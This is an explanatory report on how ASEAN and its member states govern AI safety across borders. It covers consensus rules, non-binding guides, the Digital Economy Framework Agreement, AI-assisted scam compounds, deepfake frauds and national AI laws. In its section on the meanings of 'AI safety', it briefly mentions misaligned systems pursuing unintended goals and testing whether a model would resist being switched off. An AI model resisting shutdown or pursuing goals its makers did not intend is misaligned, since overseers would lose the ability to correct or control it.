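# Cross-border AI safety governance in Southeast Asia and the role of regional research organisations

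## What is ASEAN, and what does it mean by AI safety?

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states, in a region of more than 700 million people. For most of its history it has dealt with diplomacy and trade. Since 2024 its members have also used it to work out common guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), and in October 2025 their leaders declared that they would set up a regional network for AI safety.

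Most of the advanced AI systems in use in Southeast Asia come from elsewhere. The United States, China and Europe dominate the making of global AI rules because computing power, talent and finance are concentrated there, according to *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia. A model released in California can be in use in Manila and Phnom Penh the same day, along with its faults, and neither government has much say over how the developer trained it. Cross-border AI safety governance is the effort to manage such risks jointly. Governments do part of this work through ASEAN, while technical institutes test AI systems and research organisations study the problem and advise officials.

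### Eleven members and a rule of consensus

ASEAN was founded on 8 August 1967 and has its Secretariat in Jakarta. Its members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste joined at the leaders' summit in Malaysia in October 2025, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026), so earlier sources list ten members.

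The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) sets out procedures that explain a good deal about ASEAN's later AI texts. The basic principle is "consultation and consensus". States do not usually vote, so a majority cannot bind a minority. If ten members wanted a common standard for testing chatbots and the eleventh refused, there would ordinarily be no ASEAN standard. When consensus fails, the leaders may decide how to settle the matter, but consensus is the basic principle for them too. For economic commitments, the Charter allows an "ASEAN Minus X" formula, under which some members go ahead and the others join later, but all members must first agree to use it.

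Members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN has no inspectors to examine how a member's police use facial recognition, or whether its health ministry checked a diagnostic system before buying it. The members' leaders decide how to respond to a serious breach of the Charter, and no penalty is fixed in advance. The Secretariat cannot pressure members. Its head, the Secretary-General, monitors and reports. Member states pay the Secretariat's running costs in equal shares, which gives the poorest of them a reason to keep its budget small.

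One member state chairs ASEAN each calendar year, and the chair passes round in the alphabetical order of the countries' English names. Malaysia held it in 2025 and the Philippines in 2026. On 17 November 2026 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines handed it to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, for 2027, as recorded in Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026). (The alphabet is not quite the whole story, since Myanmar comes after Malaysia and did not take the 2026 turn.)

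The chair presides over the summits and many of the ministers' meetings and brings its own projects, so the emphasis in AI policy can shift from year to year. Malaysia used its year as chair to promote the safety network. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), from the government agency MyDIGITAL, lists the network among the country's "Priority Economic Deliverables". The Philippines focused on a leaders' declaration on AI for small businesses. Wong has chosen "deeper integration, wider partnerships" as Singapore's theme and has spoken mainly of a single ASEAN market.

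### From working group to summit

A proposal on AI usually starts in the Working Group on AI Governance. ASEAN (2024) recommended such a group, with representatives from each member state, in its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, and officials set it up in March 2024. Singapore chairs it through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)* lists its tasks as drafting regional frameworks and standards, sharing research, running workshops and giving expert advice on AI to the officials above it. The group can write a text and argue for it, but it cannot approve the text on ASEAN's behalf.

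The ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, made up of senior civil servants responsible for digital affairs, oversees the working group, coordinates between the members and prepares business for their ministers. Much of the bargaining at this stage happens within each member state. Each was consulting its own stakeholders while an early framework was still in draft, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN nations collaborate on AI governance*.

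The ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting, held yearly since 2021, can approve a text as ASEAN policy for its field, as it did with the guide on AI governance in February 2024. The ministers also carry out the leaders' decisions and report to the council of ministers that supervises ASEAN's economic work. ASEAN divides its business into three "communities" (political-security, economic and socio-cultural), and the Charter's annex (ASEAN, 2007, reprinted January 2026) puts the digital ministers in the economic one. This affects the tone of the region's AI policy. In *ASEAN’s AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries*, Superamanian (2026), speaking as head of the Secretariat's digital economy division, described the guide's approach as "market driven", a balance between AI's advantages and risks.

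The ASEAN Summit, a meeting of heads of state or government normally held twice a year, is the supreme policy-making body under ASEAN's Charter, and it alone authorises new ASEAN institutions. A retreat of senior officials and telecommunications regulators was enough to establish the working group, and ministers expanded its mandate at a meeting in January 2025. On 26 October 2025, the leaders themselves adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe), leaving ministers to settle how it would operate and be funded.

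Other ministers also deal with AI. In ASEAN's *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024), the science ministers welcomed the guide and took note of the working group. The economic officials approved the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a trade treaty with provisions on AI cooperation, in May 2026, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026). ASEAN also has an Intergovernmental Commission on Human Rights (AICHR), which was set up to fulfil the Charter's promise of a human rights body and is outside the hierarchy of digital ministers and officials.

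### Soft law, treaties and kinds of organisation

Even a text that reaches the ASEAN summit can be non-binding. "Soft law" is the usual name for guides, declarations and roadmaps that states agree to but are not legally bound by. A treaty creates obligations in international law for the states that become parties to it. The ASEAN Charter is a treaty, and it requires members to take "all necessary measures", including domestic legislation, to comply with their obligations. The AI guides impose no such duty, so a member that ignores them breaks no law. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the guides' effect will depend on how closely governments draw on them in national strategies.

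The rank of the officials who approve an ASEAN agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. Leaders adopted the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe, but the network is to work on a voluntary and non-binding basis, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary written for civil society groups. The digital economy treaty, which ministers signed on 14 November 2026, is legally binding. Xinhua reported that it should enter into force in early 2027.

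A treaty is binding on states. For it to change what a company does, a member state normally has to act through its own law, and a regulator has to enforce that law. A regulator is a public authority that applies legal rules to companies or other organisations, and can usually order changes or impose penalties. ASEAN has no AI regulator. Regulators in Southeast Asia are national bodies with powers only in their own countries.

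An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests AI models and develops methods for testing them. Its staff might measure how easily a user can get a chatbot to give dangerous instructions, then report what they found to the developer, the government or the public. Such an institute generally has no power to take a model off the market. It needs access to models and people who can run the tests, and both are scarce.

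Governments or their agencies can also form an intergovernmental network, in which they share information, coordinate research or train one another's officials while each keeps its own powers. ASEAN AI Safe is planned as such a network. It is separate from the international network of safety institutes, which national institutes from several continents launched in 2024 and have since renamed, and joining one does not make a state a member of the other. Setting up ASEAN AI Safe does not by itself give any member state a laboratory.

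Regional research organisations are think tanks, non-profits and policy centres that work on AI governance across several Asian countries. They hold no public power and have influence only so far as officials listen to them. Some think tanks have a formal tie to ASEAN. The second annex of the ASEAN Charter lists "associated entities", including a long-standing network of institutes of strategic and international studies, but the January 2026 printing includes no organisation devoted to AI. AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, is not on the list.

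### Two senses of AI safety

The term "AI safety" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means preventing catastrophe from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chua and colleagues give human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation as examples, and say these could result from loss of human control or from misaligned systems, which pursue goals other than those their makers intended. In the broad sense, AI safety means managing any serious risk from AI, including fraud, bias, misinformation and job losses.

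A safety body's work would depend on which sense of "AI safety" it adopted. Under the narrow sense, its staff would examine whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or would resist being switched off. Under the broad sense, they would also examine whether a bank's lending system turns down applicants from one ethnic group, and how a scammer used a cloned voice to get money from a pensioner.

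Chua and colleagues call AI safety a "nebulous" concept and adopt a broad reading of it, with attention to institutional readiness, risk management and development. They usefully separate "catastrophic" risks from "societal" ones, but they define catastrophic risks as low in probability. Researchers still disagree about how probable such a catastrophe is, so it is odd to build an answer into the definition.

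ASEAN's own texts lean the same way. The 2024 guide lists "Security and Safety" as one of seven principles, alongside transparency, fairness, robustness, human-centricity, privacy and accountability. Its practical advice covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems trained for particular tasks such as classification or prediction. It largely leaves out the models that worry people who use "safety" in the narrow sense, though it names six risks of generative AI. By 2025 "safety" was in the title of a whole network, and its meaning had widened. Superamanian describes the network's aim as institutionalising "AI ethics, safety, governance and standards". In the declaration that created the network, ASEAN (2025) speaks of unlocking AI's potential while mitigating its "associated risks". The risks CADE picks out from the text are misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity.

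ASEAN clearly works with the broad sense of AI safety, though the narrow sense still appears. Its expanded guide of January 2025, which covers generative AI, also explores "frontier and systemic risks" from highly advanced models, according to IMDA. Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn came close to the narrow sense in Shanghai in July 2026, when he spoke of a shared consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). But this was one sentence in a speech largely about growth, trust and responsible use, with no explanation of how ASEAN would prevent this.

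Southeast Asia imports most of its AI models, and it most likely settled on the broad sense of AI safety because of what its governments are able to do. A state with a frontier developer on its soil can demand to see a model before release, or pass a law about how the developer trains it. Other states have far less influence over those decisions. They can still act where the public encounters AI, which is where most of the harms in the broad sense occur, by setting duties for banks and online platforms, deciding what their hospitals buy, and teaching people to recognise scams.

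The consensus rule also favours a broad definition. Chua and colleagues found that Malaysia sees AI as a way to become a high-income economy, while the Philippines worries more than its neighbours about jobs because so many Filipinos work in outsourced business services. Neither government would have much reason to sign up to a definition limited to catastrophe from frontier models. A broad definition can cover both countries' priorities, and it also suits officials in the economic pillar, who see public trust in AI as necessary for its spread. This explanation is an inference from the region's circumstances; the report does not give it as the reason.

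The choice is reasonable, but it has a drawback. A country that imports a model is still exposed to any catastrophe the model causes, and a state with no control over the developer has, if anything, more need of reliable tests by someone else. Chua and colleagues accept this, and want ASEAN to cooperate more on catastrophic risk and national governments to address the risks of frontier AI. A broad mandate permits that work but does not require it, so a regional body could run good workshops on scams and bias for years without ever examining a frontier model.

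## Which AI harms cross borders in Southeast Asia?

Fraud gives Southeast Asian governments their most pressing reason to work together on AI. An online scammer in Cambodia may have a victim in Seoul and move the money through Bangkok. By contrast, a biased lending system mostly hurts people in the country where the bank operates, and that country's regulator can deal with the bank. Such fraud predates AI, but syndicates now use AI to translate messages and imitate faces. Cyberattacks, deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio that imitate real people) and reliance on foreign models also cross borders, though the evidence of harm is much better for some than for others.

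### The scam industry

Criminal syndicates run much of the scam industry from guarded compounds, most of them in the Mekong countries. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *A Wicked Problem* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. Recruiters deceived most of them about the job or its conditions, and managers punish those who miss their targets, sometimes with torture. The workers pose as lovers or investment advisers to people all over the world.

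The latest estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), is that scams cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (Associated Press, *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech*, 2026). It covers East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, 2026). Investment fraud accounted for most of the money lost, and China, South Korea and Taiwan reported the largest losses (The Straits Times, *Online scam losses in Asia-Pacific region up to $147 billion in 2025*).

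This estimate covers all scams, whether or not they used AI. OECD's *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes the whole sum to AI-enabled scams.

Scam losses have very probably grown a great deal since 2023, but the available estimates do not establish that they tripled. UNODC (2024) estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, and The Straits Times reported that they had at least tripled since. However, the 2023 estimate left out Australia and New Zealand. Even setting aside that difference in coverage, the lowest estimate for 2025 is only about 2.4 times the highest for 2023. OHCHR also cites estimates of $43.8 billion a year for the Mekong scam industry and $64 billion for annual profits worldwide. These cover what the syndicates take in, while UNODC estimates what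 victims in certain countries lose, so they are not competing estimates.

OHCHR reports that the syndicates use AI for scripts, multilingual messages, choosing targets, deepfakes and money laundering, and that recruiters use it to search social media for people in financial trouble. Its researchers interviewed 19 survivors remotely and spoke to 14 officials and experts. These interviews provide good evidence about life in the compounds, but the office relies largely on other people's reports for the spread of AI. UNODC describes real-time deepfake calls and AI translation. Yet the syndicates still advertise for staff who speak German, Polish or Swedish, which suggests that translation software has not replaced fluent speakers.

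UNODC also expects the gangs to adopt agentic AI, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times' *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*, such systems could find victims, manipulate them and help steal and launder cryptocurrency. The 2025 losses are not evidence for this forecast. Better control of AI would not fix corruption, which UNODC regards as the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region, according to the same article.

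The gangs move easily, so a successful crackdown in one country can push them into its neighbours. This is a stronger reason for coordination than the technology they use. Under pressure from police, some have relocated from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to Timor-Leste, the Pacific islands and parts of Africa, and UNODC calls their search for weakly governed places "jurisdiction shopping". Others have stayed in the same country but moved into villas. A UNODC analyst told Associated Press that the raided centres "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped".

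### Deepfakes and cyberattacks

The international police organisation INTERPOL surveyed 18 countries in Asia and the South Pacific for a cyber threat assessment covering January 2024 to March 2025. The countries ranked types of cybercrime by the number of reported cases and put misinformation, manipulation and deepfakes fourth, behind scams, data-stealing malware and ransomware.

In February 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of company executives. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore nearly lost more than $499,000 in the same way. INTERPOL also cites a 600% rise in discussion of deepfakes on criminal forums and Telegram channels between February and June 2024, but nobody can convert that into a number of crimes. UNODC's researchers also describe a "huge jump" in AI-generated sexual images of children, but the press accounts don't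 include a figure.

AI's harm to relations between states is still mostly a prediction. A fabricated clip of a president threatening a neighbour could do damage before either foreign ministry had checked it. Police in several countries have already told INTERPOL about AI-generated material that defamed political leaders or inflamed social tensions. But INTERPOL's timeline of major AI-driven incidents in 2024 and 2025 consists of frauds and sexual deepfakes, with no disputes between governments.

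Cyberattacks have done considerable measurable harm, though AI's part in it is hard to isolate. A ransomware attack on Indonesia's National Data Centre disrupted more than 280 services, including immigration and airport operations, but INTERPOL does not attribute it to AI. Malware called RedLine, which steals passwords and financial data, has infected machines in Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam, the Philippines and Timor-Leste. Thieves sell the stolen data on criminal forums, and the buyers can use it against a bank or a person in another country. AI helps at the start of this process by making fraudulent emails more convincing, and INTERPOL expects it to speed up the later steps.

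More than half of the countries that responded to the survey reported that cybercrime makes up over 30% of their recorded crime. When INTERPOL (2026) announced the assessment in June, it stated that cybercrime makes up over 30% of all recorded crime across the region. That statement is stronger than the survey result, which does not cover the countries that did not respond.

Police in 26 countries worked together in Operation Secure to take down more than 20,000 malicious internet addresses and domains. ASEAN also has a regional computer emergency response team. Still, INTERPOL's members report limits on cross-border investigations and shortages of forensic tools and training, and an attacker can use the least protected country as a way into the others.

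### Dependence on models from abroad

A country that relies on a foreign model can lose access to it, or an update can change how the model behaves. The model's safeguards may also work less well in some of the region's languages. At the ASEAN-US summit in November 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States was far ahead in what he called "super intelligence" and would stay there, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed as Marcos hands chairship*.

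*AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a Cambridge policy brief (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), recommends local development to reduce this reliance on foreign AI. It cites ThaiLLM in Thailand and ILMU in Malaysia as examples and calls for dedicated funding for models in neglected languages. One reason it gives is that systems trained on little local data will serve many communities badly in a region with over 1,000 languages. The dependence is easy to document, but its harm is much harder to estimate because the worst of it would come from a withdrawal or failure of foreign systems that has not yet happened. Local models also would not protect people from scammers who use foreign ones.

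### How people in the region see the risks

The Cambridge brief also includes data from the 2021 World Risk Poll, in which Gallup surveyed 125,000 people in 121 countries. In Southeast Asia, 33% of respondents thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 39% worldwide, and 27% thought it would mostly harm them. About half of respondents in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore were optimistic, while in Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia more people expected harm than help. Across the region, 30% of women thought AI would mostly help, compared with 36% of men.

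Southeast Asian respondents worried more about data theft than about AI. Of them, 43% were "very worried" that someone could steal their personal information online, about double the global figure of 21%. Roupakia and colleagues link this fear to pessimism about AI, because 34% of the very worried expected AI to mostly help, compared with 43% of those who were not worried. The link looks weak, since the very worried were no more pessimistic about AI than the region as a whole.

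These answers measure attitudes in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Gallup asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Roupakia and colleagues also cite a 2025 Ipsos survey in which around 80% of respondents in Indonesia and Thailand agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos asked a different question, so the two polls cannot show how far Indonesians changed their minds, but the newer result is a reason not to treat the 2021 figures as public opinion in 2026. The worry about stolen data is probably less outdated, given how criminals now use such data.

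### A hypothetical fraud in four countries

The following case is invented, but it begins like the frauds in Hong Kong and Singapore. A finance manager at a firm in Penang, Malaysia, joins a video call with people who appear to be the chief executive and two colleagues, and follows their instructions to send $500,000 to an account in Thailand. The faces are deepfakes that workers in a Cambodian compound made with a US company's model.

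The manager discovers the fraud that evening. Malaysian police can open an investigation because the victim is in Malaysia, and the firm's bank can ask for the money back. Neither can freeze an account in Thailand, so they need the Thai bank to act within hours. They then need to learn who controlled the account and where the call came from.

Thai authorities can have the account frozen if they receive a request with enough detail to justify it before the syndicate moves the money. According to OHCHR, the money usually goes through the bank account of a "mule", becomes cryptocurrency and returns to ordinary banks with the help of brokers. The mule may be a captive whom the syndicate forced to hand over the account. If prosecutors in Malaysia want the bank's records as evidence, they will generally need mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state gathers evidence for another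 and which takes far longer than a bank transfer.

Only the Cambodian authorities can enter the compound in Cambodia and make arrests. They need its address and the evidence from Malaysia and Thailand that ties it to the fraud. Malaysian police would have to be careful about whom they tell, since survivors told OHCHR that operators had advance warning of raids and moved or hid the workers. The officers who enter must then separate organisers from captives. An ASEAN guideline of June 2025 directs member states not to punish trafficking victims for crimes that resulted directly from the trafficking, including cyber-scamming.

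If the scammers used the American company's model through an online account, the company can close the account and may hold records of who opened it. But it first needs a sample of the video or some account details from Malaysia, and someone has to work out that its model made the video. Malaysian police would usually have to go through the US authorities to compel the company to hand over records. If the scammers downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines, there may be no account to close or records to request. A Malaysian law on deepfake tools would not help much either, because the people using the tool were in Cambodia.

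Most of this work is ordinary policing and banking, and would be much the same if the fraudster had imitated the chief executive's voice without AI. AI governance can contribute mainly before the crime, in the United States, for instance through identity checks on users or tests of how readily a model will imitate a real person. Southeast Asian states have the least control over decisions about these measures.

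### What ASEAN has agreed on scams

ASEAN members have issued several texts on online crime. In February 2024 they set up a Working Group on Anti-Online Scam to share information and train officials, and the group has since issued the ASEAN Recommendations on Anti-Online Scams. Ministers responsible for transnational crime adopted a declaration on online job scams in August 2024 and a broader one on cybercrime and online scams in September 2025. OHCHR lists these texts and describes their purpose as cooperation and joint action by member states, but mentions no AI provisions in any of them.

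In the newest agreement, ASEAN and the United States adopted principles for combating online scams on 17 November 2026, along with ten principles for partnerships between governments and companies, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN and US Adopt Anti-Scam Principles at Manila Summit* (2026). A work plan accompanies them. The partnerships could matter a good deal because banks and online platforms can often stop a payment or an account faster than police can. But Head Topics reports no commitment specific to AI, and it is unclear whether the principles include any expectations for companies that develop AI models.

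Leaders of the East Asia Summit, which includes ASEAN countries, the United States, China and others, prepared a statement on scams for the same day. In *Southeast Asian leaders, with US and Chinese counterparts, will renew alarm*, Gomez quotes a draft that refers to criminals' exploitation of "digital and other advanced technologies". That wording is broad enough to include AI, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

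Leaving AI out can be defended on the grounds that fraud is a crime whether or not the face on the screen is real, and that a text naming particular tools will date quickly. ASEAN's AI documents also cover some of the same ground, since the declaration on ASEAN AI Safe lists fraud among the risks. General wording is adequate for freezing an account in Thailand or raiding a compound in Cambodia, but it is less useful for the American model in the Penang case, where investigators would need an agreed way to send deepfake samples to a developer and get an answer.

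## Which AI rules do the member states share, and which are binding?

The member states share two guides, a roadmap, a ministers' declaration and a masterplan that deal with AI, none of which is legally binding. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), which ministers signed in November 2026, is binding on states, but its AI provisions appear to commit them to little beyond cooperation. A company that sells an AI system in Southeast Asia therefore gets its enforceable duties from national law, which varies widely. Vietnam has a general law on AI, while Singapore, which has the region's most advanced AI industry, relies mainly on voluntary frameworks.

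### The two guides

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of February 2024 is meant for organisations that design, develop or use AI for commercial, non-military purposes. It turns its seven principles into practical tasks. A company should decide which staff are responsible for an AI system, choose how far to involve people in its decisions, look after the data and the model for as long as the system is in use, and tell customers and staff how it uses AI.

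The most specific part is the method for choosing the level of human involvement. With a "human in the loop", the system only recommends and a person decides. With a "human over the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With a "human out of the loop", the system acts alone. To choose between them, the company estimates how likely the system is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be. A person should make the decision if both are high, and the system can run by itself if both are low, as with a shopping site that recommends shoes. The company should also consider whether the harm can be undone and whether human involvement is practical.

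Lending shows how much judgement this leaves to the company. Someone wrongly refused a $50 advance can try another lender the same afternoon, but a family wrongly refused a mortgage may miss out on a house. A lender could reasonably automate the small advances and have a loan officer decide on the mortgages. But the guide has no numerical cut-offs and companies rate the harm themselves, so two lenders with the same software can reach different answers. A lender that wants to employ fewer loan officers also has a reason to rate the harm as low. Human review offers little protection if the reviewer approves several hundred scores a day.

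The method comes almost unchanged from Singapore's 2019 Model AI Governance Framework, so a company that already follows that framework has little more to do.

A company that ignores the guide faces no penalty. ASEAN's AI guides also cannot supersede national laws, as Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) points out. The guide can still have an effect if a customer writes it into a contract or a government copies it, and there is some evidence of copying. According to the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, Brunei's 2024 guide contains voluntary principles in line with the ASEAN discussions. Malaysia issued national guidelines in the same year, but it meant them to match international principles, including the OECD's own. Several similar sets of principles were in circulation by then, so it is hard to say how much of any national text is due to ASEAN.

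The digital ministers issued their second guide, on generative AI, a year after the first, according to Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video, and a single model can end up in thousands of products whose makers had no part in training it. The expanded guide therefore covers the whole supply chain and is aimed more at policymakers. It recommends that they work out how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the companies that build on it, and that they encourage external testing, incident reporting, and technical marks that record where content came from.

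Incident reporting would help with the deepfake fraud in Penang, but the guide does not create a channel for reports, and a developer in California has no obligation to answer them. Marks of origin would help less, since a fraudster can choose a model that does not add them.

### The roadmap, the Hanoi declaration and the masterplan

The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025–2030 is for governments. It covers priorities and basic policy for ASEAN as a whole, as well as actions for individual member states, adapted to their circumstances. It describes three levels of maturity in AI policy, and each state assigns itself to one. A government with no AI strategy can therefore start with the basics, while Singapore can work on harder problems.

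States place themselves on the roadmap, which makes it acceptable to those that would resent being ranked by the Secretariat or their neighbours. This also makes progress hard to judge, because a ministry can place itself too high if it wants to look modern or too low if it hopes for foreign assistance. A state that misses its targets faces no penalty.

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the Hanoi Digital Declaration on 16 January 2026. It expresses the members' commitment to closer regional work and includes commitments on AI, according to *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. The database files the declaration under "design and testing standards", but such texts are usually less technical than that label suggests. Ministers can call for standards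 in a declaration, but someone else then has to write them and specify what a laboratory should measure and what counts as a pass.

The ministers also launched a new digital masterplan to succeed the one that ended in 2025. It is a work programme for ASEAN's digital officials, who report to the ministers on whether they have carried it out, and it places no obligations on companies. The leaders' declarations on ASEAN AI Safe and on AI for small businesses are not binding either.

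### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

DEFA is a treaty on digital trade, and AI is a small part of it. Its subjects include electronic trade documents, cross-border e-commerce, digital payments, digital identity, data protection, cybersecurity, competition and the movement of skilled workers. It will replace a 2019 e-commerce agreement, according to The Straits Times' *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*.

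Two newspapers describe DEFA as setting common rules on AI. The Straits Times lists AI, alongside data flows and payments, among the subjects on which the treaty "establishes common rules". This could suggest that companies in ten or eleven countries will soon have to meet the same requirements for AI systems. The Business Times' *Asean’s economic agenda gets big push* also lists AI among the areas covered, and then refers to "harmonised rules" that could lower compliance costs.

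Statements by officials and analysts suggest that the AI provisions are much weaker. In the mandate for the negotiations, ASEAN (2023) put AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics" and aimed to establish "mechanisms for regulatory cooperation" so that standards and regulations could keep up with the technology. By contrast, it sought consistent enforcement guidelines for competition policy and a framework for members to recognise one another's digital identity systems.

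In September 2026, two months before the signing, Allan Gepty, a trade undersecretary of the Philippines, told reporters that AI agreements between ASEAN members typically fall under economic and technical cooperation, which usually means training and retraining workers. The members would have to negotiate specific programmes and projects once DEFA was in effect, SunStar reported. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, also described the treaty as a basis for cooperation on the day of the signing. CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* reports that he named AI and cybersecurity as areas in which the treaty would allow members to cooperate, because progress in them takes collective effort.

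The order of the negotiations supports this reading, because governments would probably have argued for longer over enforceable duties on AI. Negotiators had largely finished the AI provisions by October 2025, while they were still arguing about data flows, personal data, digital identity and payments, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*. The foundation explains that the subjects settled early were less sensitive, so members could agree on broad principles and cooperative measures. Officials resolved the remaining disputes in May 2026 at a three-day meeting in Manila, after ministers told them to do so. ASEAN (2026) announced the result on 30 May in a statement that mentions AI once, as an example of an emerging technology.

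Earlier treaties give another reason to expect soft wording. OECD classifies a treaty commitment as "hard" if a party is obliged to comply with it and "soft" if another party cannot enforce it. As of September 2025, Singapore was the only ASEAN member that had signed trade agreements with provisions on AI. It had signed one each with Australia, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the European Union, and a fifth with Chile and New Zealand jointly. OECD rates the AI provisions in all five as soft. In the Australian agreement, for instance, the parties share research and promote responsible AI, but Australia cannot compel Singapore to do more. The other members negotiating DEFA had less experience of such clauses and no obvious reason to want stricter ones.

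DEFA's AI provisions therefore very probably create a duty to cooperate, but they do not define how much cooperation is enough. Officials who want a budget for joint work on AI can now cite a treaty, which their finance ministry may take more seriously than a guide. Members can also add protocols with firmer commitments later. DEFA itself will not require companies to test models, explain decisions or report incidents, though a later protocol or a national law could.

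Other parts of the treaty may affect AI more than the provisions that mention it. CNA lists source code protection among DEFA's subjects. The CPTPP, a Trans-Pacific trade pact that includes Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, stops governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell its software. A similar clause in DEFA could limit what a regulator in one member state may ask of an AI supplier from another, unless an exception covers inspections. Regulators might lose little in practice, because an evaluator can learn a good deal about a model by running it and rarely needs the code that trained it.

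The rules on data are also likely to matter to AI companies, which move data between countries to train and run their systems. Gan described them as basic rules that allow data transfers, with exceptions for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Governments can apply such exceptions narrowly or very widely. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expects the treaty to be unevenly implemented in these areas because they touch on existing national laws.

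If a member state ignores a binding commitment, another member could in principle bring a dispute. Before the signing, the foundation expected DEFA to rely more on coordination between regulators, training and gradual implementation than on formal dispute settlement. The treaty also follows the "ASEAN Minus X" approach, which Gan presents as a way to avoid moving at the pace of the slowest member. Under this approach, a DEFA commitment may for some time apply in Singapore and Malaysia but not in Laos.

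DEFA's start date is not quite settled. Singapore's trade ministry puts it at 180 days after the signing, which would be 13 May 2027, while the ASEAN Secretariat says early 2027, as EconoTimes' *ASEAN Signs Digital Pact as Wong Urges Payment and Energy Links* (2026) noted. Some members also have domestic steps to complete. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March 2026 that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement. Ratifying ASEAN treaties can take a long time. A petroleum security agreement that members signed in October 2025 was still not in force 13 months later, because it needs ten ratifications.

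It is unclear whether Timor-Leste has joined DEFA. Earlier in 2026, the ten older members were negotiating the agreement and expected Timor-Leste to join "when ready", according to GovInsider's *ASEAN's digital economy framework to cement regional integration*. Press reports of the signing say only that the member states signed. It is safer to treat DEFA as a treaty between ten states until Timor-Leste's accession is confirmed.

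Once the treaty is in force, members will have to change regulations and build systems that work together. The Business Times argues that companies should care more about the timetable for these changes than about the official date. The Asian Development Bank will pledge up to $5 billion by 2030 to help implement DEFA. The first projects Gan mentioned are digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, and they do not include joint work on AI.

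### National laws and frameworks

National AI policy in the region ranges from a general statute to a few lines in a digital economy plan. The OECD compared ten member states, excluding Timor-Leste, as of December 2025. The table shows its findings for the six with the most developed policies, plus a Singaporean framework from January 2026. Drafts and bills may have changed since then.

| Country | Main AI rules or policies adopted | In preparation in December 2025 |
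|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence (binding) | Development fund and regulatory sandbox under the law |
| Singapore | Frameworks for AI (2019), generative AI (2024) and AI agents (2026), all voluntary | – |
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (voluntary) | National AI Action Plan 2030 |
| Indonesia | National strategy (2020) and roadmap (2025) | Guidelines to put AI ethics into practice |
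| Thailand | Guidelines on AI ethics and generative AI (voluntary) | A risk-based AI law, at the stage of draft principles |
| Philippines | National AI strategy | Bills on a national AI authority, job losses and data privacy |

The OECD places Vietnam, Singapore and Malaysia in its highest category, "established framework". The category measures how fully a government has worked out its policy, whether through voluntary guidelines or binding law, so it is a poor guide to what a company must do. Vietnam's AI statute is binding, but Malaysia's national guidelines are voluntary, and a supplier that disregards them breaks no AI law.

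Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It replaced most of the AI provisions in a law on the digital technology industry that was only a few months old. Like the European Union's AI Act, which influenced it, the law sorts AI systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest ones. Suppliers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. A supplier of a high-risk system must assess whether the system meets the law's requirements, manage its risks, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems also need a contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires verification, the supplier must establish a commercial presence or appoint a representative there.

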